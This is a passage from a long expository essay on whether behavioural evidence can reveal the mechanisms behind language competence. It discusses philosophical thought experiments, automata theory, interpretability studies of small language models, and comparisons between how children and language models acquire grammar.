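| Understands after ten well-chosen sentences | 10 | 100 |
| Understands after mastering the language | 100 | 100 |
| Understands after forgetting one stored item | 99 | 90 |

A real patient might lose ten sentences at once, exactly those that contain the name "a". A list of separate sentences would explain this badly, because if someone lost ten of the 100 sentences at random, the chance that they would be exactly the ten that contain some particular word is less than one in 800 billion.

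Evans's evidence is also behavioural. A researcher can find out which new sentences a learner understands, and which ones a patient can no longer understand, without examining anyone's brain. Two systems that behave alike today may have behaved differently in the past, or may do so after an injury, and those differences narrow the range of possible mechanisms. Yang reasoned similarly when he compared real children with a simulated child who only retrieved stored phrases.

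Evans expected that a full account of the nervous system would settle which description was right. Wright disagreed, because he thought neuroscientists would first need evidence about which things people learn together and lose together in order to decide which brain states count as the same state.

### Mechanisms that imitate other mechanisms

Patterns of loss can mislead, as a thought experiment by the philosopher Martin Davies shows. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog In the Space of Reasons, retells it. A speaker stores all 100 sentences separately in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. The cells need two nutrients to survive, one flowing along the rows and the other along the columns. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences containing that row's name, just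 as if she had forgotten what the name meant.

Evidence about learning would expose this speaker, since she would have had to hear all 100 sentences. Davies also considered how speakers revise what they know. Suppose a speaker discovers from one sentence that F means "is hairy" rather than "is bald". A speaker who knows words will reinterpret all ten sentences containing F, while one who has a grid of sentences will correct only that one. According to the blog, this probably doesn't solve the problem, because someone might invent another odd mechanism that imitates the pattern of revision.

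Each new pattern of behaviour rules out some mechanisms, and those that remain are more and more contrived. How much this helps depends on how seriously we take contrived mechanisms. It would be a strange coincidence if a brain fed its memories by grammatical category. Researchers have less reason to rule out strange mechanisms in a neural network, because an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers to reduce prediction errors, and nothing requires the result to be tidy.

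Wright had another objection, which applies even if no system is imitating another. If a speaker learns and loses the sentences containing the name a as a group, we have good reason to think that they share a cause. But we don't yet have reason to say that the cause is knowledge that a refers to John, because we could keep the list of 100 sentence meanings and add that one state of the brain is involved in every sentence containing a. This sort of behaviour is better evidence of how a system divides up its work than of what each part means.

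Evans himself denied that the 20 states were beliefs. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous can use that belief in many ways, such as avoiding the substance, keeping it away from children or giving it to an enemy. A rat that has merely learned to avoid the substance can only avoid it. Evans thought that our grasp of the rules of language is more like the rat's, since we use it only to speak and understand. The blog's author concludes that this grasp should not be called knowledge. Evans's evidence is therefore not enough to support Chomsky's definition of competence as knowledge of a language.

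### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block took the idea of a stored list to its extreme. He considered a test in which a judge holds a typed conversation with a hidden partner for up to an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagined a large team of programmers who list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

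When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next sentence. When the judge responds, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It will answer sensibly whatever the judge types. But Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every clever reply in advance.

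Block concluded only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour does not count as intelligence, not that an intelligent machine must work as people do. He imagined Martians who write films and scientific papers as good as ours but process information very differently, and thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, traces the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than to its inner processes. Whoever is right about intelligence, the point about mechanism still holds, because Block's machine and Aunt Bertha give the same answers by different means.

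Nobody could build a machine that holds an hour's conversation by looking up whole conversations. If people choose from 20,000 words and type 2,400 words in an hour, there are more than 10 to the power of 10,000 possible sequences, while the observable universe has roughly 10 to the power of 80 atoms. We can therefore be sure that no person or language model converses this way. But we can rule it out only because storage is limited, which we know independently of the conversation.

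A lookup table is practical for ordinary tests. The grammatical sentences from all 67,000 of BLiMP's minimal pairs would fit in a few megabytes. A program that stored them could get a perfect score without being able to judge any other sentence.

### What inputs and outputs reveal in principle

Mathematicians have worked out what someone could learn about a machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, Moore (1956) studied devices with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the device from one state to another, and each state has a fixed output.

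Imagine a box with a button and a light, where the light is on whenever someone has pressed the button an odd number of times. A machine with two states, "odd" and "even", can do this. A machine with four states can do it too, by counting 0, 1, 2, 3 and then returning to 0, with the light on at 1 and 3. The four-state machine distinguishes 0 from 2 and 1 from 3, but these differences never affect the light, so pressing the button can't reveal which of the two machines is in the box.

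*Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) describes two machines with ten states each that behave identically, although neither can reproduce the other's internal steps. The paper also proves that machines with the same behaviour share a smallest version, which is unique except for the names of its states. For the box, this smallest version is the two-state machine. A machine's complete behaviour therefore shows which differences between past inputs it has to remember, but not what else it remembers or what its parts are made of.

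Another problem is that no real test is complete. Moore proved that, for any experiment on a machine, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in a further experiment. If we press the button 1,000 times and the light behaves as expected, another machine might do the same for 1,000 presses and then leave the light off for good.

That machine would need about a thousand states to keep count, so a limit on the number of states can rule it out. The computer scientist Zvi Kohavi described how to design experiments that distinguish a machine with n states from every other machine with n states or fewer. His procedures mainly concern machines that have no redundant states and can get from any state to any other. If a machine meets these conditions and the limit is known, a finite experiment can identify it by its behaviour alone.

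Moore also found that testing a machine can destroy evidence about the state it started in. He described a machine where, for any two states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no single experiment can show which state the machine started in. Suppose pressing button 0 distinguishes state A from state B, but moves A and C to the same state. Pressing button 1 distinguishes A from C, but moves A and B to the same state. Whichever button we press first, we lose the distinction that the other would have revealed.

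If we had several copies of the machine in the same starting state, we could try each button on a different copy. Researchers can do this with language models by rerunning them from the same point as often as they like. They can't do this with two-year-olds, and no one knows how many states a child's mind has.

A language model has a finite number of possible inputs, but far too many to test in practice. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 word pieces at a time from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so it has more than 10 to the power of 4,800 possible full-length inputs. BLiMP tests 134,000 sentences.

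In 1994 the mathematician Charles Fefferman proved a stronger result about an idealised neural network. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit receives signals from every unit in the layer before. The unit multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function. Fefferman excluded certain coincidences, such as weights of exactly zero or two units in a layer with constants of the same size.

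If two such networks give the same outputs for all inputs, they must have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer and the same weights, apart from trivial differences in the order in which we list the units in a layer and in the signs of some weights. The signs can differ because the hyperbolic tangent of −x is minus the hyperbolic tangent of x, so reversing the sign of everything that goes into a unit and everything that comes out does not change the result.

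Fefferman's theorem shows that behaviour can determine mechanism when the behaviour is fully known and the range of possible mechanisms is narrow enough. But researchers would need the exact output for a continuous range of inputs, and any test of a model includes only a finite number. Models such as GPT-2 also accept only sequences of word pieces and have components that Fefferman's networks lack. For children, nobody knows the range of possible mechanisms.

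### Two networks that behave alike

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence different experiments provide about a mechanism. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, they built two small networks of on-off units that give the same answers in different ways. In both, each unit switches on if an odd number of its inputs are on, with occasional random errors, and the output appears two steps after the input. In one network, signals can loop back, and the input affects the output through all the other units. In the other, the input travels along a single chain with no loops.

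For every input, the two networks have exactly the same probability of each output after two steps. A researcher who only sets the input and reads the output at that moment therefore cannot tell which network it is, however many trials they run. Halfway through, though, one of the inner units behaves differently in the two networks. If the network is the one with loops, recording this unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

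To explain such results, He and colleagues define a quantity called the information distance, D*. Suppose that a researcher wants to establish a claim about a network, such as that its parts are connected in loops. Many possible mechanisms would make the claim false. D* measures how much evidence each trial provides, on average, against whichever of these false alternatives is hardest to rule out. It assumes that the researcher divides the trials between the available experiments in the best possible way:

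D* = max over w of [ min over rivals of Σ wₐ × KLₐ ]

Here wₐ is the share of trials that go to experiment a. KLₐ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of the logarithm of P/Q, where P is the probability that the true mechanism gives to the observed result and Q is the probability that the rival gives to it. (Strictly, the minimum includes rivals that come as close as we like to making the claim false.)

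If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim reliably. If it is above zero, any procedure that is sure to reach a verdict on a true claim needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials, where α is the highest acceptable chance of accepting the claim when it is false. He and colleagues also describe a procedure that comes as close as we like to this minimum as α gets smaller.

Suppose an inner unit in the true network switches on in 80% of trials and a researcher accepts a 5% chance of error. Under the formula, the number of trials needed then depends on how often the same unit would switch on in the closest rival network.

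| Closest rival's unit switches on | D* | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.193 | about 16 |
| 70% of the time | 0.026 | about 116 |
| 80% of the time | 0 | no number is enough |

The top row uses D* = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), and ln(1/0.05) is about 3. In the bottom row, the rival gives exactly the same results, as the two networks do for anyone who sees only their inputs and outputs. More data helps in the middle row, but in the bottom row the researcher needs a different experiment.

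The figure of 17 trials applies to choosing between two known networks. Proving that an unfamiliar network has loops would mean ruling out every possible network without them, which could take many more trials.

He and colleagues prove that for any network with loops, there is a network without loops that gives the same outputs at whatever delay we choose. This gives only partial support to the view that behaviour leaves the mechanism open, because the two networks match only at the chosen delay. The researchers emphasise that another recording or intervention can distinguish the systems in each matched pair they constructed. Reading the output at a different delay, for example, might reveal a difference without examining either network's mechanism. A researcher who finds two systems indistinguishable can therefore either look inside them or devise a better behavioural test.

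### One task, several circuits

The small networks were built to be hard to tell apart, but He and colleagues also studied language models that were not. Pythia-160m is a small model that its developers trained ten times, changing only the random numbers used in training. It has 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another.

The researchers used a task called indirect-object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". All ten versions had accuracies between 91% and 99%.

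To find out which heads carried the answer, the researchers paired sentences such as this one with others that repeat the other name, so that Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John". They ran the model on one sentence of a pair and, at the last word, replaced the outputs of a few heads with those the same heads had produced for the other sentence. They counted a set of heads as sufficient to carry the answer if this made the model prefer the other sentence's answer in more than 90% of 1,000 pairs.

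| Smallest sufficient set | Number of training runs |
|---|---|
| One head | 2 |
| Two heads | 4 |
| Three heads | 3 |
| More than two heads (smallest set found has five) | 1 |

The researchers tested each head on its own and, where necessary, all 10,296 pairs of heads. They did not test every larger set, so three or four heads might be enough in the last run. The exact numbers also depend on the 90% threshold, since a head that works for 89% of test pairs doesn't count. But the threshold cannot account for all the variation, because the best single head carried the answer for 99.4% of test pairs in one run and only 23.6% in another.

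Larger models can also produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. In a study by He and colleagues, three models from one family each named the capitals of countries correctly at least 99.9% of the time. The answer depended on exactly two attention heads in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, but on three in both the smaller and the larger model.

These results show that a model's score, which is what most comparisons of models report, is little evidence of which components produce its answers. They don't show that two language models can behave identically in every way and still work differently. A model that is right 91% of the time behaves differently from one that is right 99% of the time, even on this task. Two models with the same score may also make different mistakes, assign different probabilities to the right answer or respond differently to a longer sentence.

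A simpler experiment comes closer to comparing networks that behave the same. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to read a string of ones and zeros and track whether the number of ones was odd or even. All 30 learned to do this without mistakes. Ten of them needed two units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. The networks gave the same answers on the task's own sequences, but another test might reveal differences in their behaviour.

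Evans hoped that patterns of learning would reveal what a finished performance does not, and the Pythia models provide a test. In the training run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end, at step 143,000. Over the same period, the share of pairs for which the best single head could carry the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. Anyone who followed only the scores would have thought the model had stopped changing. But accuracy is a crude measure, and the model's probabilities for each sentence might have revealed more.

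It is also debatable whether the ten versions of Pythia use different mechanisms. Three cashiers who each add up part of a bill may use the same method as one who adds up the whole bill. Similarly, the ten versions might follow the same steps but divide them among different numbers of heads. In a discussion of consciousness, Ma and Kanai (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that one abstract description is compatible with many levels of detail. Counting heads describes a network at one of these levels, which may be the wrong one for comparing rules of grammar.

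Quine asked whether all native speakers even have the same unconscious rules. When Chomsky appeals to Japanese, he assumes that all children start with the same capacity for language, so their rules are similar enough for facts about one group of learners to help explain another. The ten Pythia models had the same design and training text, which is more than any two children have in common, yet their attention heads ended up organised differently. Inborn capacity may constrain children more tightly than design constrains a network. But a researcher who finds out how one copy of a model does a task cannot assume that another copy with the same score does it the same way.

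## The case that a model can behave like a child without explaining the child

Quine compared people who share a language to bushes trimmed into the shape of elephants, which look alike from outside although no two have the same branches. Dupre (2021), in *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?*, thinks this comparison fits a person and a language model but not two people, because inborn constraints make human speakers alike on the inside too.

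### Learning from performance

Linguists disagree about how to derive pairs of sentences such as "Mikhail wants to read regularly" and "Mikhail seems to read regularly". The sentences look alike, but Mikhail does the wanting in the first and doesn't do any "seeming" in the second. Traditional analyses derive them by two different operations, while some linguists argue that a single operation produces both. To try to settle this, a researcher could look inside a model that handles both sentences well and check whether it processes them in the same way, but Dupre argues that the result would tell us little about people.

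Dupre assumes that a grammar describes something in speakers' minds. Engineers train a language model on text, which is a record of performance, and they need only a function that generates the right strings of words. If the training succeeds completely, the model can produce every acceptable English sentence and never produces an unacceptable one. It has then learned such a function, which Dupre calls f_Perf. Linguists are looking for f_Comp, the function that people actually use to build the mental structures behind those strings. Nobody can observe these structures, so a training set can't include them.

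Dupre thinks performance differs from competence by more than random noise. If noise were the only difference, a good learner could average it out, and we could still infer competence from performance. But some of what people say may not come from their grammar. "Hello" and "ouch" do not combine with other words, and he suggests that speakers may have learned some longer patterns as exceptions, such as "Alejandro said what?" and "Saw Marcel at the shops earlier". A model would treat these as ordinary English and might build its rules around them.

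Sentences can also have structure that isn't spoken or written. Many linguists believe that speakers mentally represent "the team" twice in "The team that the millionaire bought lost", once as the subject of "lost" and once, silently, as the object of "bought". Nothing in the written sentence marks the silent copy, so the simplest way to generate such sentences may be quite unlike the human way, and training doesn't particularly favour the human way.

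The conclusion of the argument from equivalent grammars is only that two systems might differ inside. Dupre thinks we have reasons to expect that they will. Linguists choose between grammars partly by looking at other languages, studies of the brain and the mistakes that learners make, and a model that learns from English text has none of this evidence.

He concludes that models are unlikely to reveal what competence is like if mainstream linguistics in Chomsky's tradition is right that competence may only faintly resemble performance. He is "willing to bet" that the gap between the two is large but accepts that this is controversial. He limits the argument to what adults know and sets aside how children come to know it. He allows that, once linguists have described competence, models could help to test how much of it a child could learn from experience.

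One objection to Dupre's argument is that children also learn from other people's performance. Dupre agrees that a machine could in principle do what children do, but he thinks children start with inborn knowledge specific to language, while engineers rely on general learning methods. His argument therefore depends on a claim that other researchers hope to test with models. Millière points out that linguists justify the wide gap between competence and performance partly by claiming that exposure alone cannot teach a language. If models show that it can, the gap would lose some of its support, but not all, because linguists also posit silent copies to explain what sentences mean.

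Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language*, objects that models seem to recover more structure than Dupre expects. In 2020, Manning and colleagues extracted the grammatical relations between words from a model's internal states. But those relations hold between words present in the sentence, so the finding is little evidence that a model has anything like the silent "the team".

### Failing to match people in the first place

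In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that large language models are better theories of human language than anything in Chomsky's tradition. Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, replied that if models are at all like people, they should at least make the distinctions that people make after exposure to a similar amount of language. Meeting this requirement would not prove much, since a very different system might meet it too, but Katzir thinks current models fail.

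He asked ChatGPT to choose the better of two sentences built like these:

- "The guest that Mary invited and that John will ask about arrived."
- "The guest that Mary invited and that John will ask about the food arrived."

ChatGPT chose the second kind, which is ungrammatical. When "and" joins two clauses like these, a gap in one ("that Mary invited __") requires a gap in the other ("ask about __"). Katzir writes that every English-speaking child firmly grasps this. He adds that a future model trained on more text might get the answer right, but that this wouldn't affect his argument, which is about what a learner can get from the amount of language a child receives.

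He also appeals to patterns across languages. Linguists have found no language, among those they have checked, in which someone can ask "How did you know the man who broke the window?" and expect the answer "With a hammer". A theory of human language ought to explain why, and he sees nothing in the design of language models that would.

Katzir's argument about performance has held up less well. People often misread "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" but understand it when they have more time, which suggests that they already knew the rule. ChatGPT did no better with a similar sentence when he told it to think for longer. But he had to use GPT-3.5 for this test, because GPT-4 generally handled such sentences correctly. Many newer models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so extra time can now change the result.

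Other critics emphasise how models learn. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, begin by pointing out that children become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than large models process. Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) call today's networks engineering achievements but poor models of the mind and brain, partly because they learn from text alone.

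Dupre and Katzir reach similar conclusions from almost opposite premises. Dupre argues that even a perfect imitation of human speech would not explain competence. Katzir argues, mostly from behavioural evidence, that models don't imitate people well enough for that question to arise. If he is right that a model's failure to behave like people shows it is a different kind of learner, then behaviour can at least rule out some claims about mechanism.

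### Testing what a learner can learn

One way to defend the use of models is to deny that competence and performance are far apart. If the gap is small, studying models could tell us about human competence as well as behaviour, an idea for which Millière cites Linzen and Baroni (2021). In later work that Grindrod quotes, Baroni proposed treating an untrained network as a theory of which grammars are possible, and the same network after training as a grammar of one language. Grindrod himself suggests using models to study a language as a public, social thing, like a currency, rather than as something in speakers' heads. This avoids Dupre's objection, but it means giving up the attempt to explain how anyone learns to speak.

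A more useful reply is that a model can test a claim about children without resembling them. Chomsky and others have long argued that children must be born with knowledge that narrows their choice of grammar, because the speech they hear is compatible with many grammars, yet they reliably arrive at the same one. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. If a system without such knowledge learned part of that grammar from the same speech, the argument would fail for that part, even if the system learned it differently from children.

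Millière thinks language models have already undermined the strongest claims, that no general learner could acquire grammar from examples alone, however many it had. Weaker claims are about what a child can learn from the amount and kind of language children hear. Bazin and colleagues list Piantadosi, Ambridge and Blything, and Futrell and Mahowald (2025) among researchers who claim that language models refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

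To refute the claim that children need a built-in preference for a certain grammar, a model must have no such preference itself, and its training text must be no richer than a child's experience. Neither condition is easy to check. A text model gets more words than a child but never sees what people are talking about. Millière argues that such disadvantages make a success more convincing, since a child who can also see and interact should find the task easier. Engineers have also spent decades choosing network designs that work well on language, and some of those choices may have built in a preference for human-like grammar.

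Even a clear success by a model would show only that children could learn language without inborn grammar, and they might have it anyway. A failure would show even less, because the model may be a worse learner than a child.

Models do allow experiments that nobody could carry out on a child. English has an odd construction in which "a" goes with a plural noun, as in "a beautiful five days". Millière describes a study in which Misra and Mahowald removed every example of it from a collection of 100 million words and trained models on the rest. The models could still generalise to the construction, probably by drawing on related phrases that were more common. In another study, Leong and Linzen altered the training text to find out how a model learns that "The meeting lasted one hour" cannot be turned into the passive "One hour was lasted by the meeting". How often a verb appeared in the active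 and the passive clearly affected the models' judgements but did not fully account for them.

### Gaps that depend on other gaps

In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the word "who" is linked to a gap after "with", a link linguists call a filler-gap dependency. In 2023, Wilcox and colleagues found that language models predicted a gap after a word like "who", and that their predictions mostly followed the restrictions on where gaps can occur. They used these results to argue that children need no inborn knowledge to learn where English allows gaps.

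Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, tested the same kind of knowledge on harder sentences. English normally forbids a gap inside a subject, but can allow one when there is a second gap later in the sentence. Linguists call the gap inside the subject parasitic.

| | Gap after "annoy" | No gap after "annoy" |
|---|---|---|
| With "who" | I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon. (grammatical) | I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon. (ungrammatical) |
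| With "that" | I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy soon. (ungrammatical) | I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy you soon. (grammatical) |

They also tested across-the-board movement, the pattern that ChatGPT got wrong when Katzir tried it. In this pattern, two clauses joined by "and" both need a gap, as in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon". The researchers generated 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement, and compared the probabilities that seven models assigned to the critical words.

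When the sentence began with "I know who", choosing at random would have picked the grammatical continuation half the time. GPT-3 did best, with 41% of the parasitic-gap pairs and 72% of the across-the-board pairs correct. No other model exceeded 18% on parasitic gaps or 30% on across-the-board movement.

Scores so far below 50% suggest that something other than ignorance of the rule is affecting the result. A verb like "annoy" nearly always has an object after it, so a model might expect "you" whatever came earlier. Lan and colleagues therefore also used an easier criterion, which asks only whether "who" makes the gap more likely than "that" does. For each version of the sentence they calculated

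Δ = surprisal of "you" − surprisal of "soon"

and counted a success if Δ was higher after "who" than after "that". To take invented numbers, suppose that after "who" the surprisals are 4 for "you" and 9 for "soon", so Δ is −5. After "that" they are 3 and 12, so Δ is −9. The model passes, because −5 is higher than −9, even though it prefers the ungrammatical "you" after "who".

On this criterion, GPT-3 and a similar model, GPT-j, scored well, while GPT-2 stayed below 80%. The researchers estimate that a child would need about 730 years to hear as many words as GPT-2 had processed, and more than 10,000 years to match GPT-3. Two models trained on roughly eight years' worth of words from Wikipedia did much worse.

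The models might have failed because they are poor learners rather than because the text lacked the evidence. To test this, Lan and colleagues added 200 artificial sentences to about 90 million words of text and retrained one of the Wikipedia models on the result. The added sentences had either the relevant gaps or neither filler nor gap.

| | Original text | With added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps: prefers the grammatical continuation | 1.3% | 5.3% |
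| Parasitic gaps: easier criterion | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board: prefers the grammatical continuation | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board: easier criterion | 56.7% | 97.2% |

They tentatively conclude that the model could have learned the pattern if ordinary text had contained enough examples, which supports the view that children need inborn help. They had time to retrain only one model once, and acknowledge that a better general learner might find evidence in the original text that this one missed.

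There is also a simpler explanation for the improvement. Lan and colleagues mention that a model could meet the easier criterion just by associating "who" with "soon" and "that" with "you", wherever they appear. The added sentences were well suited to teaching these associations. They included "I know who John's friendship with will annoy soon", which has the same opening and ending as many of the test sentences. After retraining, the model still preferred the ungrammatical continuation in about 95% of the parasitic-gap pairs.

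So the study is good evidence against Wilcox and colleagues' claim that models have learned the whole pattern from a realistic amount of text, but much weaker evidence that the pattern is inborn. It also compared the models with what linguists report about adult English, rather than with anything children did in the same test.

### BabyLM models and speech to children

Parasitic gaps are rare and complicated, so it is worth asking how models with a child-sized amount of text do on grammar in general. In the review that Bazin and colleagues published in September 2026, even the best BabyLM score on BLiMP, 86%, was slightly below the 89% of individual adults. (For training on 10 million words, the review's main text gives GPT-BERT 81% but an appendix gives it 71%. Another entry, ELC-BERT, reached 80% at that size.)

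Models do worse on the constructions that matter most to the debate about inborn grammar. To test these, Xiulin Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench, a set of 4,500 minimal pairs covering yes/no questions, restrictions on gaps, what pronouns can refer to, and the contraction "wanna". (English speakers can say "Who do you wanna invite?" but generally not "Who do you wanna come?") A version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Performance on question formation was barely above chance at every training set size up to 50 million words.

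Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models have not shown that a learner can acquire syntax from a realistic amount of text without knowledge specific to language. They add that the models have not shown that such knowledge is necessary either, and the scores support both conclusions.

They also infer, more boldly, that children and language models are "computationally distinct". They argue that if a model learned like an infant, making its input more like an infant's should affect how well it does. Across the studies they reviewed, neither child-directed speech nor transcribed speech in general had a consistent effect. One entry won the 10-million-word track of the third BabyLM challenge with no child-directed speech in its training text.

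Comparisons that keep the model's design the same are the most informative, but their results conflict. All the models in this table are versions of GPT-2.

| Test | Words of training text | Child-oriented text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 4.3 million | 61% | 61% |
| Zorro (like BLiMP, with words common in speech to children) | 4.3 million | 61% | 61% |
| PoSH-Bench | 10 million | 65% | 49% |
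| PoSH-Bench | 30 million | 64% | 58% |
| PoSH-Bench | 50 million | 69% | 57% |

Models trained on the child-oriented text did best on PoSH-Bench at every size. Millière also reports Mueller and Linzen's finding that training on five million words of simpler language, such as speech to children, gave models a stronger preference for rules based on sentence structure than training on up to a billion words of more complex text. The benefit of child-like input appears to depend on what researchers measure.

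Even if there were no benefit, the inference would still assume that children learn grammar better from the speech around them than they would from something like Wikipedia. Nobody knows whether that is true, because no one has raised a child on encyclopedia articles. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech addressed to them. They contrast this with studies suggesting that such speech matters a great deal for learning English, but at least two of those studies are about learning words, whereas BLiMP and PoSH-Bench test grammar. If children's grammar also depends little on whether speech is addressed to them, models and children would be alike in this respect.

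Bazin and colleagues consider two explanations for the missing effect. Speech to children may be just as informative about language as adult text, but children and models may generalise from it differently. Or children may use something that a transcript leaves out, such as whether the person talking is their caretaker. The researchers believe the two learners differ either way. But the second explanation concerns what reaches the learner as well as how it learns, so a child who received only transcripts might not benefit from a caretaker's speech either.

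### The order of learning

A model's final score gives little information about how it learned, so some researchers compare the order in which children and models learn different things. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, each from a different random starting point. Every 100 training steps, they gave each copy 96 tests, most of them comparisons between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. By the end, all 48 copies scored above chance on 64 of the tests. The copies learned these in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between pairs of models.

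The researchers took their data on children from an earlier study of 54 Hebrew speakers aged between 18 months and six years. That study recorded about 150 utterances from each child at home and counted a construction as learned if it appeared in the recording. Only three constructions had a reasonable match among the tests given to the models.

| Stage | What the children said | What the models had to do |
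|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple sentences with a subject and a verb | Make the verb agree in a simple sentence |
| 2 | Questions with words such as "what" | Make the verb agree in a question |
| 3 | Relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw" | Make the verb agree across a relative clause |

The children acquired the constructions in this order, and so did 46 of the 48 models. Evanson and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at 1.6 × 10⁻³⁶, which is one-sixth to the power of 46, since three constructions can come in six orders. But this calculation treats the models as independent. They had the same design and were trained on the same text, and the researchers had already shown that the models tend to learn things in the same order. If one model matched the children's order by luck, most of the others would too. The probability of a lucky match is therefore closer to one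 in six.

The match between models and children also depends on how learning is defined. For the comparison with children, a model counted as having learned a construction once its accuracy passed 55%. When the researchers instead ranked the tests by how soon a model reached 90% of its own final accuracy, agreement in simple sentences was among the last things learned, well after some long-distance questions. They suspect that this ranking is unreliable for tests with low final scores, because a little random variation can push a model's accuracy past the threshold early.

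The models may not have learned the third construction, relative clauses, at all. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", both nouns are singular, so a model can get the verb right by matching it to the nearest noun. That shortcut fails in "The cat of the ladies is hungry", where the nearest noun is plural. When one noun was singular and the other plural, the models did no better than chance on relative clauses and barely reached chance on the second-stage test. A larger version of GPT-2, trained on far more text, got over 75% of such cases right. So the small models that followed the children's order seem to have used a shortcut at the last stage. We do not know that the children had fully mastered relative clauses either, since a single example was enough to count as having learned them.

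Rossi, Formichi and colleagues (2025), in *Acquisition in Babies and Machines*, compared more constructions, this time in Italian. They wrote 8,900 grammatical sentences of 17 types and measured how predictable the sentences were to four models. The types that children produce later were generally less predictable, but there were exceptions. Italian children are late to ask questions with "perché" ("why"), but these questions were very predictable to all four models, while simple sentences with a subject, verb and object were less predictable than expected.

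However, a construction's predictability does not by itself show when a model learned it. A construction may be improbable because the model has not mastered it or just because people seldom use it. The researchers followed only one of the four models through its training, which used three million words of speech to children. That model distinguished the three stages more clearly than the others, and the gap between the second and third stages narrowed as training went on.

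### Impossible languages

Chomsky and others have argued that language models cannot be like children because they would learn languages that no child could. An experiment by Mitchell and Bowers in 2020 seemed to support this, since networks learned verb agreement even from English with its word order reversed or shuffled. Kallini and colleagues (2024) then trained versions of GPT-2 on English altered in various ways. As Millière reports, the models predicted ordinary English best and randomly shuffled English worst, with fixed and local reorderings in between. The result for random shuffling proves little, because shuffling destroys information about the next word and even a perfect learner would predict it badly. Fixed reorderings are a fairer test, since a learner could in principle undo them, and the models still did worse on these than on ordinary English. This counts against the claim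 that models learn every language equally easily. But a model may still be able to learn a language that is harder for it, and no one can find out how a child would cope with shuffled English. Scrambled sentences also don't cover the cases that interest linguists most, such as a language that is orderly and easy to describe but allows the question about the man who broke the window with a hammer.

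### What would be evidence of a shared mechanism

Most of these comparisons test whether a model gets the right answer, but right answers are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Any learner that masters English will say "the keys are", whatever its mechanism, because that is correct English. Mistakes reveal more about the mechanism because the rules of English don't determine which ones a learner makes.

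Young children make systematic mistakes, such as using a bare verb in place of one with an ending. Evanson and colleagues found that their models were biased towards plural verbs early in training. In English, a plural verb is usually also the bare form, so a model that prefers "The cat smile" sounds rather like a two-year-old who says "He go". But bare forms are also common in text for other reasons, which could explain the models' bias. Researchers could test the two explanations in a language where the plural has its own ending. If the models' mistakes came from the same source as the children's, the models should prefer whatever form children overuse rather than the plural. Researchers would also have to remove children's own speech from the training text. Bazin and colleagues point out that much of CHILDES, the usual source of speech to children, consists of what the children said, and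 a model could learn their mistakes by copying them.

A shared order of learning would mean more if the frequency of the constructions did not explain it. Evanson and colleagues accept that their models may have learned simple sentences first because these are more common, and children may do so for the same reason. The most useful constructions to test are those that children learn earlier or later than their frequency would predict. Italian "why" questions may be one example, and the models did not behave like children on them.

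Another test is whether the two learners respond alike to a change in their input. Researchers cannot keep a construction from a child, as they can from a model, but they can use the differences that already exist between families. Millière describes networks trained on transcripts of the speech a single child heard. Researchers could train one such network for each of many children. If the networks respond to their input as the children do, each should predict its own child's progress better than the other children's. Such a match would be hard to explain by the general properties of English, which all the children share.

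Differences between languages offer a similar test on a larger scale. Aguado-Orea found that Spanish-speaking children lagged behind their parents in how freely they combined verbs and endings, while English-speaking children did not. A model design that learned as children do should show the same contrast when trained on each language. BabyBabelLM, a collection of texts meant to resemble children's input, now allows such comparisons in more than 45 languages, but its contents vary a great deal from one language to another. The Dutch part, for example, contains very little transcribed speech, so if a Dutch model learned something later than an English one, the texts might be the reason rather than the language.

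## What a failed test shows

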